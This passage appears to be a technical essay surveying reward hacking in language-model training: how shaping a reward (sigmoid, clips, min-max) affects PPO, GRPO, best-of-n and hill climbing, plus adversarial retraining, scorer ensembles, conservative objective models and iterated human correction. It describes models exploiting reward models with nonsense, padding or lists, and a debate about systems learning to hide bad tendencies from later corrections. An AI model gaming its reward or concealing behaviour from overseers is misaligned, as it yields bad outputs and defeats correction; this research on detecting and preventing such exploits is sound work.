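|---|---|
| Starting model, for reference | 50.0% |
| None | 0.1% |
| Clip to a moving band | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid | 47.6% |
| Min-max scaling | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid | 70.8% |

Training on the unshaped score ruined the model. When asked for help with a presentation on chips in aerospace, it wrote about "enchanting architectural mosaics" and celestial gardens. Several of the failed runs began to go wrong when the proxy score reached about 6, and the score never exceeded that level under the sigmoid or min-max scaling.

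The damage was also much smaller when Fu and colleagues capped the reward at 5, using min(r, 5), or when they left the score alone and raised the penalty on KL divergence from 0.01 to 0.1. The sigmoid run and the run with the heavier penalty ended with similar proxy scores, but the sigmoid run had the higher win rate. This is the best evidence that the sigmoid does more than make training stop earlier.

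The second principle also has some support. Fu and colleagues tried a curve that is bounded, like the sigmoid, but nearly flat at the start and steepest at a lead of 3 points over the reference, where the predicted preference is 95%. Its early win rates were lower than the sigmoid's, and it led to reward hacking later on. For all the shaping methods, the predicted preference matched the judged win rate only up to about 80%, or a lead of 1.4 points, so this curve increased the reward fastest where the prediction was no longer reliable.

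With a second epoch of training, min-max scaling failed but the sigmoid still worked. With Llama3-8B and another set of dialogues, however, the sigmoid's win rate stayed above 60% for a long time and then showed signs of hacking near the end. Fu and colleagues suspect that this happened as the sigmoid approached its upper limit. A language model judged all these comparisons, so the win rates are also a proxy for what people would prefer.

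### Why the moving clip failed

The clip in the table limits the score to within one standard deviation of its mean, and training keeps updating both the mean and the standard deviation. Fu and colleagues don't establish why this clip failed while a fixed ceiling helped, but the formulas suggest an explanation.

Suppose scores early in training average 2, with a standard deviation of 1, so the band runs from 1 to 3. As the model's scores improve, the band rises with their mean. Once the average reaches 8, the band runs from 7 to 9, and an answer that scores 9 earns more than one that scores 8, although both are well past the level where quality collapsed. If scores follow a bell curve, about 68% of answers fall inside the band, where each extra point still counts in full. The clip only limits how much unusually high or low answers count.

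If the running mean lags behind the current scores, most answers could score above the band for a while and all get the same reward. The incentive to score higher would return once the mean caught up, because the band moves with the mean, unlike a fixed ceiling of 5.

Min-max scaling also changes during training, since it subtracts the lowest score seen so far and divides by the distance between the lowest and the highest. Its success may come from the division, which shrinks each point more as the range of scores widens. If the scores seen so far span 15 points, one extra point adds only 1/15 to the reward, which has the same effect as making the KL penalty 15 times heavier.

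The log-sigmoid has an upper limit of 0 but no lower limit. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) justifies it on the grounds that improving an already good answer should bring diminishing returns, whereas every extra point of a Bradley-Terry score counts the same. Fu and colleagues set r_ref to the 85th percentile of the reference scores, so their curve starts to level out later than one centred on a typical reference answer. That could explain part of their version's weaker result.

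### Searches that weigh the size of a gain

If the reference score is 5, two candidate answers that score 12 and 40 lead it by 7 and 35 points. The sigmoid turns these leads into 0.99909 and a number less than 10⁻¹⁵ below 1, so the gap between the two answers shrinks from 28 points to 0.0009.

This strongly affects policy gradient methods such as PPO, which change the probability of an answer in proportion to how far its reward is above or below the expected reward. If the model writes these two answers equally often, the sigmoid weakens the push towards the second by a factor of about 31,000. But moving from a reference-level answer to the one that scores 12 still raises the reward by 0.499, nearly the largest increase possible.

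The KL penalty can then outweigh the remaining incentive. With a penalty of 0.005 per nat, Fu and colleagues' default, the best policy multiplies the original odds between two answers by e^(gap/0.005). A gap of 28 points gives a factor of e^5600, so the model would write the answer that scores 40 even if it was originally extremely improbable. A gap of 0.0009 gives a factor of 1.2, so if the answer that scores 12 was originally a thousand times more likely, it remains more than 800 times more likely. Saturation affects sampling methods such as QAlign in the same way.

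Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove in general that training slows when a model's likely answers get similar rewards. The time needed for a given improvement is at least proportional to the variance of those rewards raised to the power −1/3. In the example, the sigmoid cuts the variance nearly a billionfold, which raises this minimum time about a thousandfold. Razin and colleagues regard such flatness as a defect because it can make training slow even when the reward model is perfectly accurate, but it is useful where the score has stopped tracking quality.

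Some algorithms partly undo the saturation. GRPO (group relative policy optimization) draws a group of answers to each prompt and compares them with one another. *Training Reasoning Models on Saturated Problems via Failure-Prefix Conditioning* (2026) gives the calculation, in which each answer's advantage is

(reward − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε),

where ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If four answers score 12 and one scores 40, their advantages are −0.5 and 2. The sigmoid leaves these almost unchanged, as long as ε is much smaller than the gap, because dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the small gap again.

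The sigmoid does make a difference in a group with more varied scores. Suppose that five answers score 4, 5, 6, 12 and 40. These are the advantages of the top two:

| Score | Advantage from the raw score | Advantage after the sigmoid |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | −0.10 | 1.05 |
| 40 | 1.96 | 1.05 |

The sigmoid makes training encourage both answers equally. Without it, training would slightly discourage the answer that scores 12, because the extreme score raises the mean above 12.

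In Fu and colleagues' experiments with GRPO, the sigmoid was only slightly better than the plain score, and only late in training. They report that GRPO didn't have the same hacking problem. Its win rate fell in the later stages, but so did the proxy score. They attribute the difference to GRPO's normalisation, which also cancels any linear rescaling, so min-max scaling can have no effect.

### Searches that only compare scores

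Best-of-n sampling and strict hill climbing need to know only which of two outputs scores higher, and the sigmoid never changes that because it is strictly increasing. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) note in *Whether or Where?* that best-of-n depends only on the ranks of the scores, so any strictly increasing transform leaves its choice the same. The sigmoid also leaves a hill climber's local peaks and uphill routes unchanged. A climber at the text that scores 12 still moves to a neighbour that scores 40, even though the sigmoid shrinks the gain from 28 to 0.0009.

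In ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, the sigmoid of a large enough lead rounds to exactly 1. The sigmoid of a lead d falls short of 1 by about e^(−d), and 32-bit numbers near 1 are about 6 × 10^−8 apart, so this happens once d reaches about 17. With a reference score of 5, all outputs that score above about 22 then tie. A climber that accepts only improvements stops there, and a best-of-n search has to choose among the tied outputs in some other way. Rounding can hide small improvements even before that point. At a lead of 15, an edit has to add about 0.2 points to the raw score to move the sigmoid by one rounding step.

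The number format determines where this happens. In the 16-bit format bfloat16, the sigmoid rounds to 1 at a lead of about 6, so outputs scoring 12 and 40 tie. In 64-bit arithmetic, the limit is about 37. A carefully computed log-sigmoid still gives different values for different leads up to at least 87 in 32-bit arithmetic, because it approaches 0, and floating-point numbers are spaced far more closely near 0 than near 1.

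Rounding at a lead of 17 probably comes too late to help much. On the Llama-based Skywork scorer, GPT-5's answers averaged 17.48. With such an answer as the reference, 32-bit rounding would stop the search at about 35. One kind of gibberish averaged 33.64, so the search could still reach scores that high with the sigmoid in place.

A sigmoid makes no difference to a climber comparing single outputs, because it preserves their order, but it can change the order of averages. This matters when developers search for a single set of instructions that works well across many prompts, since they sometimes score each candidate by its average. Suppose the reference is 5 and ten answers all start at 5. One edit to the instructions raises one answer to 40, and another raises all ten to 7. The first adds 3.5 points to the average raw score and the second adds 2, so a greedy climber takes the first. After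 the sigmoid, the first adds 0.05 to the average and the second adds 0.38, so the climber takes the second.

### Ties above a hard ceiling

A hard clip changes which output best-of-n chooses. When several samples reach the ceiling, they tie, and if the search breaks ties at random, it is equally likely to choose any of them.

Suppose that 90% of answers are ordinary and have a true quality of 0. Another 9% score higher and have a quality of 1. The top 1% of scores belong to answers that exploit the reward model, with a quality of −1. A ceiling at the 90th percentile makes the good answers tie with the exploits. Average quality is then as follows:

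| Samples | No ceiling | With the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.08 | 0.08 |
| 10 | 0.46 | 0.52 |
| 100 | −0.27 | 0.80 |
| 1,000 | −1.00 | 0.80 |

Without a ceiling, more samples eventually make the search return an exploit nearly every time, whereas with one, nine out of ten winners above the ceiling are good, however many samples the search draws. But if the top 1% were excellent, with a quality of 2, the ceiling would reduce the result with 1,000 samples from 2.00 to 1.10, because the search can't distinguish excellent answers from exploits when both score c.

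The case for a ceiling therefore depends on how often the top scores are bad. Gui and colleagues tested several learned reward models on public sets of answers to questions with checkable solutions, looking for cases where best-of-n search chose worse answers as n grew. Such cases were rare, and all of them were in code generation, which suggests that a ceiling would often discard useful information. However, the sets had only 32 answers per prompt. A fault confined to the top 1% of scores would affect only about 28% of selections from 32 answers, and many more in a larger search.

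A search can get the benefit of a ceiling without drawing a thousand samples if it draws one answer at a time and stops at the first one above the ceiling. *Latency-Aware Adaptive Best-of-N* (Jacobson, Xie and Frazier, 2026) analyses this rule as a way to save computing power. Suppose another draw is worth the computation only if it raises the expected percentile of the best answer by at least c, on a scale from 0 to 1. The search should then stop at the first answer above percentile 1 − √(2c). For c = 0.005, this is the 90th percentile, which takes ten draws on average to exceed. In the example above, the rule would give an average quality of 0.80, the same as a thousand samples with the ceiling.

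Ties don't always matter much. Jacobson and colleagues stored rewards in bfloat16, which left only 6% to 40% of a prompt's 960 scores distinct on average, depending on the models. The ties lowered the average percentile of the best-of-n winner by about 0.001 at most. Rounding creates many plateaus, each covering a narrow range of scores, whereas a hard clip creates one covering every score above c.

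A strict hill climber stops as soon as it reaches this plateau, because no neighbour can score above c. A climber that also accepts equal scores keeps moving, but its moves no longer depend on quality. Suppose it picks a position and a new token at random and accepts the change if the text stays on the plateau. If the plateau is connected, the climber will visit every text there equally often in the long run. With a thousand meaningless texts on the plateau for every good one, it would spend 99.9% of its time on nonsense, even if it first arrived at a good text. A search that uses a clipped score should therefore reject ties.

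GRPO also stops learning from a group of answers when they all have the same reward, because every advantage is then zero. A developer who clips an unreliable score wants this to happen. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) treats it as a problem, because it aims to keep the model learning from prompts on which all its answers already get high rewards. Its most effective remedy was to add wrong answers to the group so that the rewards differ again.

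### What reaches the ceiling first

A ceiling helps if the first outputs to reach it are good, which depends on the search as much as on the scorer. Suppose an answer has a proxy score of 3 and a true quality of 3, and the ceiling is 5. One search adds 1.5 points of quality and 0.5 of error. Another lowers quality by 1 point and adds 3 of error. Both reach the ceiling and stop, the first with a quality of 4.5 and the second with 2.

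Fu and colleagues' training was apparently more like the first search. It started from a model that already wrote fluent answers, and win rates rose with the score early on. The trouble began at a score of about 6, so capping the score at 5 removed the incentive to push it that high.

Token-level editing is more like the second case. When Tamber and colleagues edited rejected answers until they outscored the chosen ones, most of the results were nonsense. A ceiling set at the chosen answer's score would have stopped the editing at similar nonsense. A lower ceiling would have stopped it sooner, which would have damaged the answers less but not improved them. The static that LeNet classified as digits is a similar case. A ceiling is safer when the score comes from a checklist of facts that a program can verify.

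The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) concludes that reshaping a reward stops working when optimisation is too aggressive, and recommends also limiting how far the model drifts. The late hacking in the Llama3-8B run is consistent with this conclusion. For a hill climber, the corresponding limit might be a maximum number of edits or a minimum probability under the original language model.

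Capping the score also requires choosing a ceiling. Fu and colleagues found that quality collapsed at a score of about 6 by comparing the model's answers with the starting model's after every tenth of an epoch, but that figure applies only to their reward model. Subtracting a reference score removes the arbitrary zero point but does not correct for scale. If a reward model's scores were spread twice as widely, they would reach the flat part of the sigmoid after half as much improvement.

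## Retraining and combining scorers

Capping the score doesn't change how outputs are scored below the cap, so a search can still reach the cap by producing nonsense. Changing the scorer could make the score fall as outputs move toward nonsense. Developers mostly try this by retraining a scorer on outputs that fooled it, or by combining several scorers that make different mistakes.

### Training on the failures a search finds

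Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, automate the retraining. They use reinforcement learning to train a language model to write responses that one reward model, the target, rates highly and a second rates very low. Such strong disagreement suggests that a response is unlike the training data and probably bad. Milder disagreement is a much weaker sign. The correlation between disagreement and a gold model's score was −0.70 among the responses that the search produced, but only −0.05 among ordinary responses.

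Each failure then becomes the rejected response in a new training pair, and an ordinary response with an above-average score becomes the preferred one, so nobody has to label the pair. If a network still scored the failure 5 points higher than the preferred response, its Bradley-Terry loss on that pair would be about 5, compared with 0.69 for a tie, so training strongly penalizes the mistake. Bukharin and colleagues add about 1,000 such pairs to the original data, train a new reward model from scratch and search again.

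Before retraining, the search nearly always worked. In a simulated setting with a gold model in place of people, it succeeded on every test prompt against a reward model with 8 billion parameters. It also produced responses that three leading public reward models preferred to ordinary ones. These are the shares of cases in which a judge disagreed with the reward model:

| Target | People | DeepSeek-R1 | Llama 405B |
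|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 27B | 100% | 99% | 99% |
| Llama-Nemotron, 70B | 83% | 71% | 24% |
| Nemotron, 340B | 79% | 76% | 82% |

The 24% may mean that the failures fooled the judge as well, a possibility that Bukharin and colleagues raise for AI judges in general.

They retrained 8-billion-parameter reward models rather than these three. The search succeeded less often as the rounds went on, and they stopped after two because it no longer worked. The scorer may still have had faults, because the search relies on a second reward model to identify bad responses and so misses any error that both models make. Adding many more than 1,000 pairs also made later results worse, perhaps because the failures were too similar.

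Language models trained against the retrained scorer stayed better than their starting point for two to three times as many steps as those trained against an ordinary scorer. In the simulated setting, peak quality rose only a little. Retraining therefore mostly postponed the downturn, and it tripled the computing time from 224 to 672 GPU-hours.

### How much longer the climb becomes

Tamber and colleagues ran a similar comparison using hill climbing instead of reinforcement learning. Their search edits a rejected answer until it outscores the chosen one, for up to 512 steps. They trained one reward model with 3 billion parameters in the ordinary way, and another with an extra penalty whenever a slightly altered text outscored the original. The step counts below cover only successful searches, and are calculated from published averages that count each failure as 512 steps.

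| Kind of edit | Success, ordinary scorer | Success, robust scorer | Steps, ordinary scorer | Steps, robust scorer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and shuffled words | 93% | 63% | 68 | 136 |
| Swaps guided by the gradient | 95% | 65% | 73 | 141 |
| Swaps suggested by a language model | 99% | 97% | 45 | 70 |

The robust training included the first two kinds of edit but not the third, which still succeeded almost as often as before. Training on one kind of failure often gave little protection against another. For instance, adding an unrelated sentence to a good answer raised the ordinary scorer's rating 2.3% of the time. Training on such insertions alone cut this to 0.03%, but gradient-guided swaps still succeeded 92% of the time.

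Robust training made the climb about twice as long where it worked best, but most rejected answers could still be changed to outscore the good one. The same general method gives image classifiers more meaningful gradients, but with text scorers, many paths through nonsense evidently still lead to higher scores. The retraining helped ordinary RLHF slightly. An AI judge preferred answers from language models trained against the robust scorer in 46% of comparisons and the alternative in 43%, and those models also drifted less from the original.

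In *Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking*, Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026) leave the scorer unchanged and train an auditor to recognise exploits from the scorer's internal activity. They then reduce the reward for responses that look like exploits. An auditor trained in one domain helped suppress exploits in others, which is more encouraging than the poor transfer between kinds of edit. But the auditor is also a learned model, so a long enough search might find responses that exploit both.

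### The lowest of several scores

The obvious way to combine scorers into an ensemble is to average their ratings, but using the lowest rating is more cautious. Suppose scorers A, B and C each give a good answer 4 points. A has learned to rate answers higher when they contain a stock phrase, while B and C rate those answers slightly lower. All three have learned to rate padded answers higher. Neither the phrase nor the padding improves the answer.

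| Text | A | B | C | Mean | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Good answer | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Stock phrase added once | 9 | 3 | 3 | 5 | 3 |
| Stock phrase added twice | 14 | 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| One paragraph of padding | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Two paragraphs of padding | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 6 |

A climber that maximizes the mean score keeps adding the phrase, because the increase in A's score outweighs the other two. A climber that maximizes the lowest score leaves the phrase out, because adding it reduces that score. Padding raises all three scores, so no way of combining them could reveal that it is worthless.

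In *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), Coste, Anwar and colleagues tested both rules and a third, which subtracts a multiple of the variance from the mean. With a multiplier of 0.5, the third rule would give the first three texts in the table 4, 1 and −10 points, and leave the padded texts at 5 and 6. The experiments used five reward models trained on the same data with different random seeds, and a gold model to measure quality.

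In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 samples, neither cautious rule led to overoptimisation, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. Averaging the scores did lead to overoptimisation when those labels were wrong. Under reinforcement learning, the cautious rules only reduced overoptimisation, and eliminating it also required a small KL penalty. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large. *Provably avoiding over-optimization in Direct Preference Optimization without knowing the data distribution* (2026) applies the lowest-score rule to a method that trains a language model on comparisons without a separate reward model.

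Using the lowest score can also create new local peaks. For example, with two possible edits, scorer A might add 2 points for the first and subtract 1 for the second, while scorer B does the reverse. Each scorer is additive, so each has a single peak. The lowest score is 0 with neither edit, −1 with one and 1 with both. A climber that makes one edit at a time therefore gets stuck at 0, even though making both edits would raise both scores. Using the lowest score may thus stop a climber early for reasons unrelated to quality. The mean of additive scorers is still additive, so it doesn't create these local peaks.

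The rule also works only if the reward models' scores share a common zero. If one model scores every answer to a prompt 10 points lower than the others, its score is always the lowest, and the ensemble is no better than that one model. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) addresses this by adding a term to the training loss that keeps the average of the two scores in each pair near zero.

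### Errors that every scorer shares

To find out where the differences between scorers come from, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained five language models from scratch with different random seeds, then made five reward models from each. Reward models with different pretraining disagreed more about unusual outputs than those with shared pretraining, and made better ensembles. In one test on summaries, best-of-n sampling beat the starting model 90.0% of the time with an ensemble of differently pretrained reward models, 87.3% with an ensemble that shared pretraining, and 85.3% on average with a single reward model.

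Even in the more varied ensembles, the reward models shared some errors. After an assistant was trained against one ensemble, about half of its answers contained lists, compared with about 8% of the answers in the preference data. In other experiments, summaries doubled in length, or became shorter and left out numbers after training for factual accuracy. In each case, every member of the ensemble had rewarded the change. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that reward models usefully score borderline answers differently, but may all extrapolate in the same wrong way far from their training data. Most designs from the cautious ensemble of protein networks similarly failed beyond ten mutations.

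Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, explain why adding more scorers helps less and less. If J scorers have equally large errors with an average correlation of ρ, their mean is as accurate as the mean of

J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

independent scorers. With ρ = 0.5, four scorers are worth 1.6 independent ones, and no number of scorers is worth more than 2. In one of their experiments, a panel of four was worth about 1.5. That figure may be too low, because they measured errors against another learned judge, and any mistake by that judge looks like an error shared by the whole panel.

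They also prove that the scores alone can't reveal a shared error. If padding did improve the answer in the example above, the table would look the same. Detecting a shared error takes outside evidence about quality, such as a person's judgement or a test that a program can run.

Afrin and Shihab show that if the errors have light tails, the winner of a search among n candidates is scored too high by at most √(2v log n) on average, apart from any constant offset, where v measures the spread of the ensemble's error. With a thousand candidates and normally distributed errors of standard deviation 1, this limit is 3.7 points for one scorer and 2.9 for four scorers with ρ = 0.5, and adding more such scorers never brings it below 2.6. The result extends to a search that uses earlier scores to choose its next candidate, but only if the errors meet the same condition at every step. A hill climber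 may well break that condition, since each step starts from where the last one found a higher score.

Their comparison of rules favours ensembles, but not the lowest-score rule in particular. A small language model wrote 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems, and five judges scored them. Ranking the answers by mean score picked a correct one for 10.0% of the problems, ranking by lowest score for 10.8%, and using the best single judge for 7.5%. These differences are too small to show which rule is best. At least one of the 32 answers was correct for about 37% of the problems, so every rule missed most of the available improvement. Across all the judges, using five instead of one significantly reduced how much the winning answer's score overstated its quality, and slightly improved the choice.

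### Scorers that mark down their own ascents

Trabucco, Kumar and colleagues (2021), in *Conservative Objective Models for Effective Offline Model-Based Optimization*, made the search part of the scorer's training. They wanted to design proteins, robots and materials using only past measurements. As they train a network to predict those measurements, they repeatedly start from designs in the data and take 50 steps of gradient ascent on the network's own score. Training then minimises

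½ (mean squared error on the data) + α (average score after the ascent − average score on the data),

where α sets the degree of caution. The second term lowers the score where the ascents end and raises it on the data, so a region the search likes has to earn its high score through the measurements.

This caution can also hide real improvements. Suppose the data are two designs, at x = −1 and x = 1, with measured values of −1 and 1, and the scorer is a straight line with slope s. Without the penalty, the best slope is 1. An ascent moves each design by ks, where k is the number of steps times the step size. If each training update treats the end points as fixed, the slope settles where s = 1 − αks, which gives

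s = 1 / (1 + αk).

When k = 2.5, an α of 0.4 halves the slope and an α of 4 reduces it to an eleventh. A neural network can fit a curve, so it can give lower scores to designs outside the data while still matching the measurements. But Trabucco and colleagues warn that too large an α would keep the search from leaving the data, so they adjust α during training to keep the gap between the two average scores below a limit.

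The final search starts from the best design in the data and takes the same 50 steps, so it stays in the region where training has lowered inflated scores. The method was best on four of seven design tasks, and did 1.16 times as well overall as the best earlier method. It stops the climb after a set number of steps, whether or not the score has peaked, although the results changed little when Trabucco and colleagues varied that number.

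The protection covers only places that the training ascents reach. For example, the score of the three-unit ReLU network peaks at x = 1, falls to 0 at x = 2 and then rises forever. Small-step ascents from data between 0 and 2 would all end near the peak and never reach the slope beyond 2, but a search that began at 2.1 could still climb it.

*Conservative objective models are a special kind of contrastive divergence-based energy model* (2023) later found that the method uses the same network for a design's predicted value and its probability, so a design with a higher score also counts as more typical of the data. This works against designs that are excellent but unusual. The paper proposes separate models for value and probability, and adds random noise to the ascent to produce more varied designs. It demonstrates the problem with the shared model on a toy spiral dataset, which is limited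 evidence about harder design tasks.

### How often people have to check

People can also keep correcting a scorer during the search. In a 2023 debate about an essay on vulnerable machine learning systems by FAR AI, a safety research organisation, one commenter argued that this would be enough, since a reward model only has to be right about the system's current outputs. Each batch of new judgements makes a little more optimisation safe, and the search can move on to outputs that people will judge in the next batch. On this view, a reward model that is easy to fool needs more judgements. The commenter thought that the number needed was already affordable and would fall as models improved.

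A defender of the essay agreed that enough rounds would probably produce an accurate reward model, but thought this might take an enormous number of judgements if people had to correct most failures one by one. Teaching a system to outperform people could also take far more training than bringing out abilities it already has, and people might then be unable to supply judgements fast enough to stop it from exploiting the scorer. Both sides accepted that long optimisation against a scorer that nobody updates would probably fail without a strong limit on drift. The gibberish that Zhang and colleagues reported came from a run with no such limit and no updates to the scorer.

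They also disagreed about the harm from exploiting a reward model. The commenter expected it to make a system less useful, which developers would notice and fix. The defender worried that rewarding bad behaviour even briefly might create a tendency that later corrections would teach the system to hide. That concern applies to a model whose weights carry over between rounds, but much less to a climber that edits one text and then starts over.

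Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025), in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, tested repeated retraining of the reward model, with a gold model supplying the judgements. In each of four rounds, they collected comparisons of the latest language model's answers to 1,000 instructions, retrained the reward model and trained the language model for 6,000 steps. In the first round, quality collapsed once the KL divergence passed about 200 nats. In the fourth, quality stayed well above the collapsed level even at high divergence. Retraining on the comparisons from every round worked better than using only the newest.

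The improvement flattened after three rounds, however, and some overoptimisation remained whatever the design. Restarting each round from the original language model was the most reliable choice, and models that continued from the previous round often couldn't recover from early overoptimisation. The essay's defender had proposed a similar restart, so that the final model would never have trained on rewards for behaviour that people later rejected. The experiment used small models (the largest reward model had 160 million parameters) and a gold model whose judgements, unlike people's, weren't affected by fatigue or changes of mind, so it doesn't show how many human judgements a large system would need.

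For local search, the dispute is about how quickly updates make long runs safe. Suppose each edit has a 0.1% chance of starting the climber along a proxy-specific direction. The chance of this happening at least once is about 10% over 100 edits and more than 99% over 5,000. The commenter would expect each update to lower the chance per edit, so people could check less and less often. The defender would expect a long run to keep exposing new gaps in the scorer. If a scorer has 1,000 gaps and each update closes half of those that remain, about one is left after ten updates, but getting that far would take 999 updates if each closed only one gap.

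The measurements so far only partly support the commenter's view. Updates would have to cut the risk per edit nearly fiftyfold to bring the risk over 5,000 edits back down to 10%. Retraining achieved only a twofold or threefold improvement in the experiments, and rounds after the second or third added little.
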